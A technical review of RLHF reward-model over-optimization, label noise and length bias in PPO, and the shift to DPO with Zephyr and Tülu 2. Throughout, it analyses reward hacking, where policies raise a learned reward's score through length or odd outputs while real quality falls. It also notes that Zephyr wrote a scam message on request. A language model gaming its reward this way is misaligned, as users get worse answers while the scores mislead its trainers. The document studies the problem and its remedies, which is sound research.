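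Rare mistakes therefore matter far more in training than in a test. Suppose one in every 1,000 of the SFT model's answers is bad but scores higher than any other answer. A test set of 1,000 pairs contains about two such answers, so the mistake lowers the measured accuracy by at most about 0.2 percentage points. But if someone samples 1,000 answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, it will be a bad answer 63% of the time. PPO searches differently, but it also makes high-scoring answers more common with every update. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, explains that a reward model can be accurate on average while optimization concentrates on the answers the model overrates most.

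### The over-optimization curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect at OpenAI before the open attempts began. Human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter InstructGPT reward model, the "gold" model, to label 100,000 pairs. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs and optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy. They used the gold model's score as the measure of true quality.

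Gold scores rose at first and then fell, while the proxy's scores went on rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fit the gold scores well:

- Best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- PPO: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are fitted constants, and this β is unrelated to the KL coefficient. For PPO, the formula peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the gain in quality is βd. If training continues until the KL is about 7.4 times its value at the peak, the gain falls to zero.

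The size of the reward model had almost no effect on α in the PPO runs, but β fell steadily as the reward model grew. With invented values of 0.3 for α and 0.1 for β, quality peaks at a KL of 55, with a gain of 0.74. Lowering β to 0.08 moves the peak to a KL of 245 and raises the gain to 1.25. A smaller reward model therefore allows less improvement, and quality peaks at a lower KL. A team that copied another project's training length but used a smaller reward model, such as DeepSpeed-Chat's default of 350 million parameters, could easily have trained past the peak.

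Reward models of every size also did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Going through 2,000 pairs four times didn't help, but using 8,000 different pairs helped a lot. Above the threshold, more data improved gold scores and reduced over-optimization, though less regularly than larger models did. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the original work gave no explicit law for dataset size. The threshold is probably higher for human data, because the gold model's labels contained no random errors.

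Policy size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the smaller one because it started out better, but both peaked at nearly the same KL. So these results don't suggest that outsiders over-optimized because their policies were small. Their 7-billion-parameter reward models weren't small by the standards of this experiment either, so the quality of their data is a more likely problem.

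One riddle in the paper shows how the search goes wrong: "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Using a proxy with 12 million parameters, the best of 10 answers was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a description of a tornado. Its proxy score was 0.90 and its gold score was −0.34. (Single questions are erratic, and with 30,000 samples the winner was a pothole, which the gold model liked.)

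Gao and colleagues separate two reasons for the gap between proxy and gold scores. The first is noise. If the proxy's score is true quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves, then an answer that scores s points above average has an expected true quality of

s × (variance of quality) / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

above average. When the two variances are equal, an answer that scores 2 points above average is really only 1 point better. This is disappointing, but a higher score still means a better answer, so noise of this kind can't explain why quality eventually falls. They attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike the training data. If longer answers were always better in the training pairs, for instance, the reward model may go on rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

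In these experiments, the KL penalty worked like early stopping. It limited how far the policy moved, but at any given KL the gold score was the same with or without it. This conflicts less with the MOSS-RLHF results than it seems to, because a team without a gold model can't see when the gold score peaks, and a penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point may still prevent the run from failing. Gao and colleagues also warned that their result could be very sensitive to the settings.

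Collecting new labels during training should help more. If a team covers the same distance in k equal rounds and trains a new reward model for each, the formula predicts an extra gain of βd log k. With the first set of invented values, four rounds would add about 1.0 to the original 0.74. The prediction assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, and it must fail for large k, but it suggests how much gain outsiders with one fixed dataset may have missed.

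Overoptimization also occurs in methods without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula describing it in PPO also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgments as the measure of quality.

### Wrong and ambiguous labels in HH-RLHF

AlpacaFarm had shown that randomly flipped labels cause over-optimization. In January 2024, the Fudan group looked for wrong labels in HH-RLHF, a dataset that many open projects used. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models from Llama 2 7B on the same HH-RLHF pairs, each in a different random order. For every pair, they subtracted the score of the rejected answer from the score of the one the labeler preferred, and called the average difference over the ten models the preference strength.

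About 25% of the training pairs had a negative strength, meaning that the ten models, on average, scored the rejected answer higher even though they had trained on these labels. Many other pairs had strengths close to zero. In one pair, with a strength of 0.003, a user asked for help with an outdoor running routine, and both answers asked what kind of running or program the user wanted. Another pair had a strength of 9.16; one answer refused to give out a singer's home address and the other supplied it.

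To check the measure, the group had GPT-4 label the validation pairs and compared its choices with the original labels:

| Validation pairs | GPT-4's agreement with the original label |
|---|---|
| 500 with the lowest strength | 16.4% |
| 500 near zero | 54.4% |
| 500 with the highest strength | 95.6% |

The group then split the training data into tenths by strength and trained a new reward model on each. The models trained on the two lowest tenths did worse than chance on the validation set, and those trained on the next two performed at about chance. By this test, 40% of the dataset was not useful on its own for training a reward model.

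This evidence does not prove that a quarter of the labels are wrong. The ten models share an architecture and a dataset, so they probably share biases, which could lead most of them to disagree with a careful labeler who preferred a short, correct answer. GPT-4 has its own biases. HH-RLHF also mixes helpfulness and harmlessness labels, so a model that learns to favor refusals may disagree with a sound helpfulness label. The evidence is strongest at the extremes, where GPT-4 and the ten models clearly agree.

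#### What the corrections changed in PPO

Wang and colleagues tried several corrections. Flipping reverses the labels of pairs that look wrong. Label smoothing, a softer option, trains the reward model to be less than certain about a label. An adaptive margin makes the reward model separate the two scores by more when the preference is strong:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y preferred) − r(x, y rejected) − margin)

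If the scores already differ by 2, the ordinary loss is only 0.13 and training has little left to do. A margin of 2 raises the loss to 0.69, so the scores keep moving apart. (The paper's printed formula has the margin outside the logarithm, where it would have no effect on training, so this is the version it presumably intended.)

The group ran PPO with each reward model and, to make differences easier to see, left out the KL penalty.

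| Reward model | KL and perplexity during PPO |
|---|---|
| Standard | KL rises sharply late in training; both fluctuate |
| Margin only | The same instability |
| Flipped labels | KL rises steadily; perplexity stays fairly stable |
| Flipped labels and margin | Steady |
| Smoothed labels and margin | Steady |

The margin improved the reward model's accuracy but did not stabilize PPO. Correcting the labels did stabilize it, even though the corrected models scored lower on the original validation set than the standard and margin-only models. Those two scored higher because they had learned errors that the training and validation labels shared. A team that chose its reward model by accuracy on that set would therefore have picked one that made PPO unstable.

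These runs also qualify the claim by Zheng and colleagues, in the first Fudan report, that limits on the policy are the key to stable training. With cleaner labels, PPO stayed stable without the KL penalty, at least for 2,000 iterations. In the earlier experiments, the penalty may have helped partly by protecting the policy from bad labels.

In GPT-4 evaluations, all four modified reward models led to clearly better answers to harmful prompts than the standard one. The improvement on ordinary requests was smaller, which the group suspected was because learning to be helpful conflicted with learning to be harmless.

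The standard reward model's representations of preferred and rejected answers also overlapped heavily. To separate them, the group added a contrastive loss based on SimCSE, a method that passes the same text through the model twice with different random dropout. The loss pulls the two resulting representations together and pushes those of other texts away. With this change, PPO's rewards became more stable and its answers slightly better.

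The same report addressed the shift in the policy's answers with a method called MetaRM. It samples answers from the current policy and briefly adjusts the reward model to spread their scores further apart. It then learns from the original human-labeled pairs at that adjusted point, so it needs no new labels. Human judges preferred answers from the resulting policy to ordinary PPO's by 67% to 5% on helpfulness, with the rest tied, and by 54% to 27% on summaries. Repeating the process helped for three rounds on dialogue and four on summaries, after which quality fell. Such a limit is unsurprising, because spreading the scores apart doesn't guarantee that the better answer gets the higher score.

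### How much of PPO's gain was length

A reward model can also learn the wrong lesson from correct labels. Singhal and colleagues studied two datasets besides the Stack Exchange one. WebGPT contains 19,600 human comparisons of long answers to open-ended questions. RLCD contains 40,000 pairs of conversational replies written by a language model that was told to be helpful in one and unhelpful in the other.

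To separate length from everything else, the team sorted answers into groups that spanned 20 tokens each and compared rewards before and after PPO within each group. Any gain that remained could not come from a shift to longer answers. The team also ran PPO with a reward that ignored the content completely:

reward = 1 − |length / target length − 1|

| | WebGPT | RLCD |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of always choosing the longer answer | 55.7% | 63.1% |
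| Reward model's accuracy | 61.5% | 80% |
| Average length before PPO, in tokens | 100 | 59 |
| Average length after PPO, in tokens | 230 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 27% |
| Win rate over the SFT model, standard PPO | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the SFT model, length-only PPO | 56% | 64% |

On WebGPT, nearly all of the increase in reward came from longer outputs. Simulated annotators rated outputs about equally whether the model was trained with a learned reward model or with a formula that counts tokens.

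Length alone may not explain why the answers improved. On WebGPT, length-only PPO produced answers averaging 118 tokens, barely longer than the SFT model's, and still won 56% of comparisons. Choosing the longest of eight SFT answers gave 141 tokens but won only 48%. Without the KL penalty, length-only PPO won 53%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discourages repetitive filler, so the policy has to reach the target length with more descriptive text. It is safer to conclude only that the policy learned little from these reward models that it could not have learned from a crude rule.

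Changes to PPO didn't solve this. The team tripled the KL coefficient, discarded long rollouts, subtracted a length penalty and rescaled the rewards. When training still worked, answers remained longer than the SFT model's and earned less reward than standard PPO's. Several runs failed to raise the reward at all, perhaps because the policy had little to improve besides length.

That pointed to the reward models, which tended to score longer answers higher. When the team scored eight answers to the same WebGPT question, the correlation between length and reward was 0.72. Balancing the data so that longer answers had no advantage removed the correlation but cut the reward model's accuracy to 52.6%, close to chance. On RLCD, the same balancing barely changed the correlation. Adding pairs in which the losing answer belonged to a different question roughly halved the correlation on WebGPT without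 lowering accuracy, and PPO then produced 139-token answers that did about as well as the earlier 230-token ones. On RLCD, adding these pairs made the answers worse.

The reward models' training records suggest where their bias toward longer answers came from. Throughout training, the models scored the two answers in most pairs almost equally. Their confident predictions were mainly on pairs where the longer answer was labeled better, and their confident mistakes were mostly on pairs where the shorter answer was. Wang and colleagues saw something similar in HH-RLHF. When they trained on only the 10% of the data with the strongest preferences, the loss quickly fell to almost zero and the model learned superficial patterns.

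A reward model for harmlessness slightly favored short answers, since refusing is usually safe. PPO with that model didn't lengthen answers, though they eventually became strange in other ways. DPO on the same WebGPT data raised the average length from 100 to 164 tokens, which again suggests that the preference data was at least partly responsible for longer answers.

### Uneven scores across tasks

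The ranking loss only compares answers to the same prompt, so it doesn't make scores comparable across different kinds of prompts. Peng, Song and colleagues at Tencent AI Lab described the effects in *Stabilizing RLHF through Advantage Model and Selective Rehearsal* (September 2023). Their Chinese preference data covered 61 tasks, and their reward model's average score varied widely between tasks. Code generation and question answering scored very differently, although the team expected their scores to be similar.

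The policy can't change the prompt, so this wouldn't matter if a perfect value model subtracted the average score for each one. Real value models are far from perfect, and Peng and colleagues argue that PPO can carry the style of high-scoring code answers over to ordinary questions. StackLLaMA's backticks may be a related case.

Their Advantage Model scores an answer by how much better it is than the policy's expected answer to the same prompt:

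a(x, y) = r(x, y) − expected reward for prompt x

The model learns to estimate the expected reward, since nobody can list every possible answer. Its loss has the usual ranking term and two more that keep scores within a margin m, which the team set to 2.5:

−log σ(m − a(x, y preferred)) − log σ(m + a(x, y rejected))

The first of these terms adds only 0.08 to the loss when a preferred answer scores 0. It adds 0.69 at a score of 2.5 and 2.58 at a score of 5, so it penalizes extreme scores more.

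Ranking accuracy on HH-RLHF rose only from 69.25% to 69.43%, but the scores became better calibrated. The probability implied by a difference in score came closer to the true chance that the ranking was right, and the average calibration error fell from 4.70 to 3.48.

The team then trained a 176-billion-parameter policy with each reward model for 100 steps. GPT-4 compared the resulting policies with the SFT model on general prompts and on a "forget set" of examples like those from supervised fine-tuning.

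| PPO with | General prompts: win / lose | Forget set: win / lose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | 12.7% / 12.6% | 16.9% / 29.3% |
| Advantage Model | 14.9% / 10.4% | 9.7% / 8.4% |
| Advantage Model and rehearsal | 15.8% / 9.8% | 10.3% / 8.0% |

The remaining comparisons were ties. In rehearsal, the policy also trains on its own best early answers, which the team selected from many topics. Standard PPO gained nothing on general prompts and lost skills the model already had, and normalizing its rewards with a moving average didn't prevent instability. The Advantage Model mostly prevented damage but improved only slightly on the SFT model. These runs used private data and a single automated judge, but they show that uneven scores could also harm PPO training for a policy 25 times the size of LLaMA 7B.

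### Better tests for reward models

In 2023 outsiders had no standard way to compare reward models. *RewardBench* (2024) provided a public set of prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, covering chat, reasoning and safety. Reward models soon did very well on it. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder version with 1,865 prompts, mostly unpublished requests from real users. For most prompts the reward model has to pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. Scores were about 20 points lower than on the first benchmark. The best model reached 84.1% overall but only 66.3% on precise instructions, such as avoiding a certain letter.

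Malik and colleagues found that the benchmark predicts how useful a reward model is for best-of-16 sampling, with a correlation of 0.87 across 113 reward models, but predicts usefulness for PPO much less reliably. They ran PPO with 17 reward models, starting from an SFT model that averaged 54.1 on a set of standard tests. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies, which averaged around 60 on the same tests. Some of the highest-scoring reward models barely improved on the SFT model.

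The difference came from how well the reward model matched the policy. Results dropped sharply when the two came from different versions of a base model, or when the reward model was trained on different kinds of prompts than PPO used. Malik and colleagues therefore advise researchers to copy a good reward model's training recipe instead of downloading the model itself. Many 2023 projects trained their reward model and policy from the same base, but those that relied on HH-RLHF still had a mismatch because its answers came from Anthropic's models.

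### Whether PPO still exploits reward models

Recent experiments with HH-RLHF confirm that PPO can raise a reward model's score while making answers worse. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained four newer base models on the dataset's helpfulness data with ordinary PPO. With Gemma 2 9B, the score kept rising for a while as answers got worse, and the win rate eventually fell to zero. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed in a similar way, Gemma 2 2B declined more slowly, and only Qwen3 4B improved throughout.

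Reward shaping changes the reward before PPO uses it and leaves the reward model alone. Fu and colleagues recommend a reward that rises quickly at first and then levels off below a fixed maximum. Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), compares each answer with one from the SFT model:

reward = σ(r(policy's answer) − r(SFT model's answer))

The reward is the probability, according to the reward model, that a person would prefer the policy's answer. Improving from a tie to a lead of 2 points raises the reward from 0.50 to 0.88. Going from a lead of 5 points to one of 10 adds less than 0.01, so the policy gains almost nothing from extreme scores.

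The team compared PAR with other remedies on Gemma 2 2B, using a different preference dataset. These are win rates against the SFT model after one pass over the data, with a correction for length:

| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 0.1% |
| Standardized rewards | 0.03% |
| Rewards clipped to within one standard deviation of the running mean | 0% |
| Average of five reward models' weights | 60.7% |
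| Rewards rescaled by their running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| PAR | 70.8% |

Clipping probably failed because its limits follow the running mean, so they rise as the policy finds higher scores. PPO-max used similar clipping but with a KL coefficient of 0.05, ten times the value here. The weaker KL penalty here makes ordinary PPO look worse than it has to. In a separate test, Fu and colleagues raised the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 and got a lower reward but a higher win rate.

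PAR mainly keeps quality high for longer during a run, so a team is less likely to stop at the wrong time, but it hardly improves the best model the run produces. The reward also levels off while quality is high, which a team without human judges can use to decide when to stop. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) notes that shaping has its own risks, because each added term gives the policy something new to exploit. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) recommends combining shaping with limits on the policy, because limits don't fix an unreliable reward and a reshaped reward can't withstand very aggressive optimization.

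## The move to offline preference methods: DPO, Zephyr and Tülu 2

Shaped rewards and cleaner labels made PPO more reliable, but training still involved four models, rollouts and a reward model that the policy could exploit. From April 2023, other researchers tried to learn from preferences without most of these components. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that open projects eventually settled on, came out on 29 May 2023. It became common only that autumn, after Hugging Face used it to train Zephyr and the Allen Institute for AI used it to train Tülu 2. PPO was as hard to run in June as in October, so its difficulty alone does not explain why researchers switched when they did.

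### Three alternatives from spring 2023

Three teams published simpler methods than PPO in April and May 2023. Their complaints about PPO were nearly the same: it used too much memory, had too many settings and trained slowly.

Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *RRHF*, moved the writing of answers to before training. For each prompt they sampled four answers from the starting model, added the two in the dataset, and scored all six with a reward model. The policy then learns to rank the answers in the same order. Its own score for an answer is the average log-probability per token:

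p(y) = log π(y|x) / number of tokens in y

For every pair of answers that the policy ranks wrongly, the loss adds the difference between their scores. If the worse answer scores −1.0 and the better one −1.4, the loss is 0.4, and it falls to zero once the order is right. A second term fine-tunes the policy on the best answer. The method uses no value model or reference model, and the reward model scores all the answers before training starts. The implementation needed only 30 more lines of code than ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

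Google researchers took a similar approach to summarization. The loss that Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023) describe in *SLiC-HF* is

loss = max(0, δ − log π(y preferred) + log π(y rejected)) − λ log π(y target)

The first part is zero once the preferred answer's log-probability exceeds the rejected one's by δ, which the team set to 1. The second part is ordinary fine-tuning on a good summary, which keeps the policy near the SFT model without a second copy of that model in memory. In one version, the SFT model generates eight summaries per post and a separate ranking model sorts them into pairs. In the other, called SLiC-HF-direct, the policy trains directly on the human-labeled pairs.

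*RAFT* (reward-ranked fine-tuning; Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) keeps more of the original pipeline. It in effect runs AlpacaFarm's expert iteration for many rounds, fine-tuning each time on the best of up to 32 answers per prompt. The policy generates new answers in every round, so RAFT is not an offline method. Its advantage is that only one model has to be in memory at a time, because sampling, scoring and training are separate jobs.

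| Method | Models in memory during training | Source of the answers | Separate reward or ranking model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 4 | New rollouts at every step | Yes, throughout training |
| RRHF | 1 | Sampled before training, plus the dataset's own | Yes, before training |
| SLiC-HF with sampling | 1 | Sampled before training | Yes, before training |
| SLiC-HF-direct | 1 | The dataset | No |
| RAFT | 1 at a time | New samples in every round | Yes, in every round |
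| DPO | 2 | The dataset | No |

All three teams reported results at least as good as PPO's, but none had a strong PPO baseline of its own. Yuan and colleagues ran PPO with settings that trlX provided for a different model. Human annotators preferred RRHF to PPO in 27% of comparisons and PPO to RRHF in 25%, with the rest tied. Zhao and colleagues called implementing and tuning PPO "non-trivial" and compared their summaries with ones OpenAI had released in 2020. People preferred SLiC-HF by 66% to 34%, but when the team replaced its ranking model with an ordinary reward model, the lead shrank to 56% to 44% and was no longer statistically significant.

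Dong and colleagues ran PPO on LLaMA 7B with eight 48 GB GPUs. Full fine-tuning with PPO ran out of memory, so they used LoRA for PPO and full fine-tuning for RAFT. They also did not change the generation settings, because the KL estimate seemed to fail with more complicated ones, as it had for StackLLaMA. Their human evaluators preferred RAFT to the better-performing PPO run by 44% to 32%. These comparisons are good evidence of how much trouble capable teams had with PPO, but weak evidence of what it could achieve.

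### Deriving the DPO loss

DPO has a firmer theoretical basis than these methods. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the objective that PPO maximizes in RLHF, the average of

r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

where r is the reward, π the policy and π₀ the reference model. Dividing by −β turns this into a quantity to minimize, the average of

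log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] − r(x, y)/β = log [π(y|x) / (π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β))]

The denominator on the right is almost a probability distribution over answers, except that it does not sum to 1. Dividing it by its own sum, Z(x), fixes that:

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) over all answers y

The quantity to minimize is now the KL divergence between π and π*, minus log Z(x). Z(x) does not depend on the policy, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical, so π* is the optimal policy. Compared with the reference model, π* gives more probability to answers with high rewards, and this shift is sharper when β is small.

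Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers and β is 0.1:

| Answer | Reward | Reference model's probability | Optimal policy's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.53 |

Here Z is 2.79. For a real language model, Z is a sum over every text the model could write, which nobody can compute. Researchers therefore kept using reinforcement learning even though they already knew the formula for the optimal policy.

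Rafailov and colleagues used the formula in reverse. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log [π*(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. The term β log Z(x) is the same for both, so it cancels. In the example, the difference between C and A is 0.1 × [log(0.53/0.20) − log(0.18/0.50)], or 0.2, which matches the table without using Z. Putting the policy in training in place of π* gives the DPO loss:

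loss = −log σ(β log [π(y preferred|x) / π₀(y preferred|x)] − β log [π(y rejected|x) / π₀(y rejected|x)])

This is the reward model's loss, but each answer's score is now β times the logarithm of how many times more likely the policy is to write that answer than it was before training. Because the score comes from the policy rather than a separate reward model, minimizing the loss trains the policy directly.

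#### The loss for one pair

At the start of training the policy is a copy of the reference model, so both scores are zero and the loss is log 2, or 0.69, for every pair. After some training, one pair might look like this (the log-probabilities are invented):

| Answer | Log-probability, reference model | Log-probability, policy | Difference | Score at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | −40 | −38 | +2 | 0.2 |
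| Rejected | −35 | −39 | −4 | −0.4 |

The scores differ by 0.6. Since σ(0.6) is 0.65, the loss is 0.44.

Each update raises the preferred answer's log-probability and lowers the rejected one's, weighted by β × σ(score of rejected − score of preferred). The weight is 0.050 at the start and 0.035 for this pair. It would rise to 0.088 if the policy scored the rejected answer 2 points above the preferred one, so training concentrates on pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues also tried unlikelihood training, which raises one probability and lowers the other without this weight. On summarization, it produced text that repeated the word "when" dozens of times.

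### What DPO removes and what it still assumes

DPO has no separate reward model, value model or rollouts, so it does not need advantages, clipping or reward normalization. The generation settings that gave StackLLaMA negative KL estimates also have no effect on DPO training. DPO still uses a reference model, but that model does not change, so a team can compute its probabilities once in advance and then unload it. The DPO loss takes about ten lines of code, and most of the bugs in the PPO reproductions of 2023 and 2024 have no counterpart in DPO.

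DPO still assumes, like RLHF, that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, and it still needs a good SFT model, a value for β and reliable labels. Rafailov and colleagues proved that the log-ratio form can represent any reward function, up to a term that depends only on the prompt, so DPO loses no generality by using it. But the equivalence with RLHF applies to the optimal policy. With a limited set of pairs, the two methods can produce different policies, because PPO also trains on answers that appear in no pair and relies on the reward model to score them.

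Their procedure also assumes that the reference model generated the answers in the pairs. When another model generated them, Rafailov and colleagues advised first fine-tuning on the preferred answers to bring the reference model closer to the data.

### The evidence in the DPO paper

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks with models of up to 6 billion parameters. In the easiest, writing positive film reviews, they could measure the true reward with a sentiment classifier. DPO earned more reward than PPO at every KL divergence, even when PPO trained on the classifier's own scores. This suggests that the weak part was PPO's optimization, at least in their implementation, because both methods pursue the same objective and that PPO run did not rely on a learned reward model.

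For summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's output to human-written summaries about 61% of the time, and PPO's 57%. When human judges compared the two methods directly, they chose DPO in 58% of cases. On the same comparison, GPT-4 chose DPO 54% of the time when its prompt asked for a concise summary, but only 47% of the time when the prompt did not mention concision.

The dialogue experiment, on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, is the closest to building a chatbot, but it has no working PPO baseline. The team tried a public PPO model trained with trlX but found no prompt or sampling temperature that made it beat an untuned 2.8-billion-parameter model. They used best-of-128 sampling as a rough substitute for PPO, and DPO did about as well or better. Havrilla and colleagues later trained good PPO models with trlX on similar data, so the public model's failure was poor evidence about PPO's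 limits. It does show what an outsider looking for a good open PPO model would have found in May 2023.

### How DPO can fail

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so it can fall while the preferred answer becomes less likely. In the pair above, the log-probabilities changed by +2 and −4. If they had changed by −3 and −9 instead, the scores would still differ by 0.6 and the loss would still be 0.44, but the policy would be only a twentieth as likely to write the preferred answer as before. Researchers call this likelihood displacement. Probabilities must sum to 1, so the lost probability goes to answers outside the pair, and the loss doesn't measure whether those are any good. Displacement is more likely when the two answers have similar wording, since lowering the probability of one tends to lower the other's too. To detect it, a team has to track the preferred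 answers' log-probabilities separately from the loss.

The KL penalty is also weaker than the derivation suggests. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the constraint as implicit in the use of the reference model, and training never measures how far the policy has moved on answers it generates. Each pair in a typical dataset has a single label, so the loss keeps falling as the two answers' scores move apart. A loss of 0.01 requires a gap of 4.6 between the scores. At β = 0.1, the ratio of the two answers' probabilities has then changed by a factor of e⁴⁶. In practice, the policy stays near its starting point in large part because the learning rate is low and training makes few passes over the data.

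Gaps in the data cause a third problem. If no pair contains an answer made of backticks, DPO cannot learn directly that such answers are bad. PPO would at least generate one and have the reward model score it, though StackLLaMA's reward model got that score badly wrong. A month before DPO, Dong and colleagues had made the general argument that, according to offline reinforcement learning theory, the data must include the answers the best policy would give, and that this is very hard because there are so many possible answers.

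SLiC-HF-direct, DPO's closest relative, showed the effect early. Its loss fell as expected, but its summaries kept getting longer. The version trained on the SFT model's own summaries did not have this problem, and Zhao and colleagues suspected that text written by other models was the cause. RRHF also improved when Yuan and colleagues sampled new answers from their trained model and trained again. People preferred the new model in 10% of comparisons and the earlier model in none.

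DPO also suffers from over-optimization. Rafailov and colleagues noticed a slight decline in quality late in training and asked whether over-optimization was the cause. Later experiments found that quality rose and then fell, as it does with PPO.

### Zephyr

In October 2023, *Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023) presented the model that made DPO popular. The Hugging Face team knew PPO well. Beeching, Belkada and Lambert had worked on StackLLaMA, and Huang and von Werra published their reproduction of OpenAI's PPO code that same month.

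Zephyr started from Mistral 7B, then the strongest open model of its size. For supervised fine-tuning, the team used about 200,000 conversations written by GPT-3.5 Turbo, which it had filtered from the 1.47 million in UltraChat. The preference pairs came from UltraFeedback, a new dataset with 64,000 prompts. Each prompt has answers from four different models, which GPT-4 rated for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. The team took the highest-rated answer as the preferred one and picked the rejected one at random from the other three, which gave more variety and harder comparisons than always using the worst answer.

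The final model went through one epoch of supervised fine-tuning and three of DPO, with β at 0.1 and a peak learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷. Experiments typically took two to four hours on 16 A100s, or 32 to 64 GPU-hours. StackLLaMA's final PPO run used about ten times as much.

| Model | Preference training | MT-Bench score | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | DPO | 7.34 | 90.6% |
| Xwin-LM 7B | PPO | 6.19 | 87.8% |
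| Llama 2 Chat 70B | RLHF | 6.86 | 92.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | RLHF | 7.94 | 89.4% |
| GPT-4 | RLHF | 8.99 | 95.3% |

GPT-4 judges the answers on both benchmarks. On MT-Bench, it grades answers to two-part questions from 1 to 10. DPO looked very promising because a 7-billion-parameter model trained with it beat Meta's 70-billion-parameter chat model on MT-Bench. But the table can't show that DPO is better than PPO, since Xwin-LM, which was trained with PPO, started from a different base model.

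The team's own breakdown of the stages shows how much DPO itself added:

| Training of Mistral 7B | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| DPO without supervised fine-tuning | 4.76 | 30.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | 6.64 | 85.7% |
| SFT, then more SFT on UltraFeedback's best answers | 6.19 | 78.5% |
| SFT, then one pass of DPO | 7.00 | 86.1% |

Tunstall and colleagues describe a large increase from DPO on both MT-Bench and AlpacaEval. But one pass of DPO added only 0.4 points on AlpacaEval, with a standard error of 1.2, so only the MT-Bench gain was clear in this test. The final model, trained for three passes, scored higher on AlpacaEval. Fine-tuning on only the best answers made the model worse, much as FeedME had failed in AlpacaFarm, so the rejected answers seem to matter.

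DPO overfitted heavily. After one pass, the model ranked every training pair correctly, yet its benchmark scores kept improving with more passes. However, if supervised fine-tuning had lasted more than one pass, further DPO passes made the model worse.

The team gave practical reasons for choosing DPO. It needed no sampling during training, learned from a fixed dataset, and took only hours to run. The paper does not mention failed PPO runs. It warns that GPT-4 favors long answers, even when they may be wrong, and models trained on its own output. The team did not train for safety, and when asked for a scam text message, Zephyr wrote one and added a disclaimer.

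### Tülu 2

Zephyr left open whether DPO would work on much larger models. A month later, Ivison, Wang and colleagues applied Zephyr's recipe to Llama 2 at three sizes in *Camels in a Changing Climate* (2023). They first fine-tuned each model on 326,154 examples, then ran three passes of DPO on UltraFeedback with Zephyr's learning rate. For the 70-billion-parameter model, DPO took about seven days on a 512-core TPUv3, a cluster of Google's AI chips.

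| Size | AlpacaEval, SFT → DPO | MT-Bench, SFT → DPO | Answer length in characters, SFT → DPO | TydiQA, SFT → DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 73.9% → 85.1% | 6.30 → 6.27 | 1,248 → 1,437 | 46.4 → 44.5 |
| 13B | 78.9% → 89.5% | 6.70 → 7.00 | 1,034 → 1,414 | 53.2 → 39.7 |
| 70B | 86.6% → 95.1% | 7.49 → 7.89 | 1,011 → 1,414 | 53.6 → 35.8 |

DPO raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 8 to 11 points at every model size, though answers also became 15% to 40% longer, and AlpacaEval did not yet correct for length. Scores on general knowledge and coding hardly changed. The large drop was on TydiQA, a test of multilingual question answering, which Ivison and colleagues attributed to training data that was mostly in English. This was another case of DPO lowering performance on a skill for which the preference pairs provided little useful training.

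They also found that UltraFeedback contains prompts from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, and dropped the test from their comparisons. Zephyr's paper had cited its TruthfulQA score as one sign that DPO improved academic results, so that score deserves little weight.

Ivison and colleagues said they chose DPO for "the simplicity of its implementation" and that it looked promising for large models because it avoided PPO's engineering complexity. They did not run PPO and listed a comparison at scale as future work.

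### Why researchers switched

The difficulty of PPO was part of the reason. According to Lambert in *Lecture 6* of a later course, many groups were struggling to reproduce RLHF in the open when the DPO paper appeared, and most models described as "aligned" had only had supervised fine-tuning. Many open projects had no working PPO run to switch from, so DPO was probably the first preference training that worked for them.

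PPO's difficulty doesn't explain the timing of the move, however, because researchers could already have switched to DPO in June 2023. Lambert dates the discovery of the right data and settings for DPO to about the fall of that year. In *How RLHF works, part 2*, published in his Interconnects newsletter 17 months after ChatGPT's release, he counted five months from the DPO paper to Zephyr.

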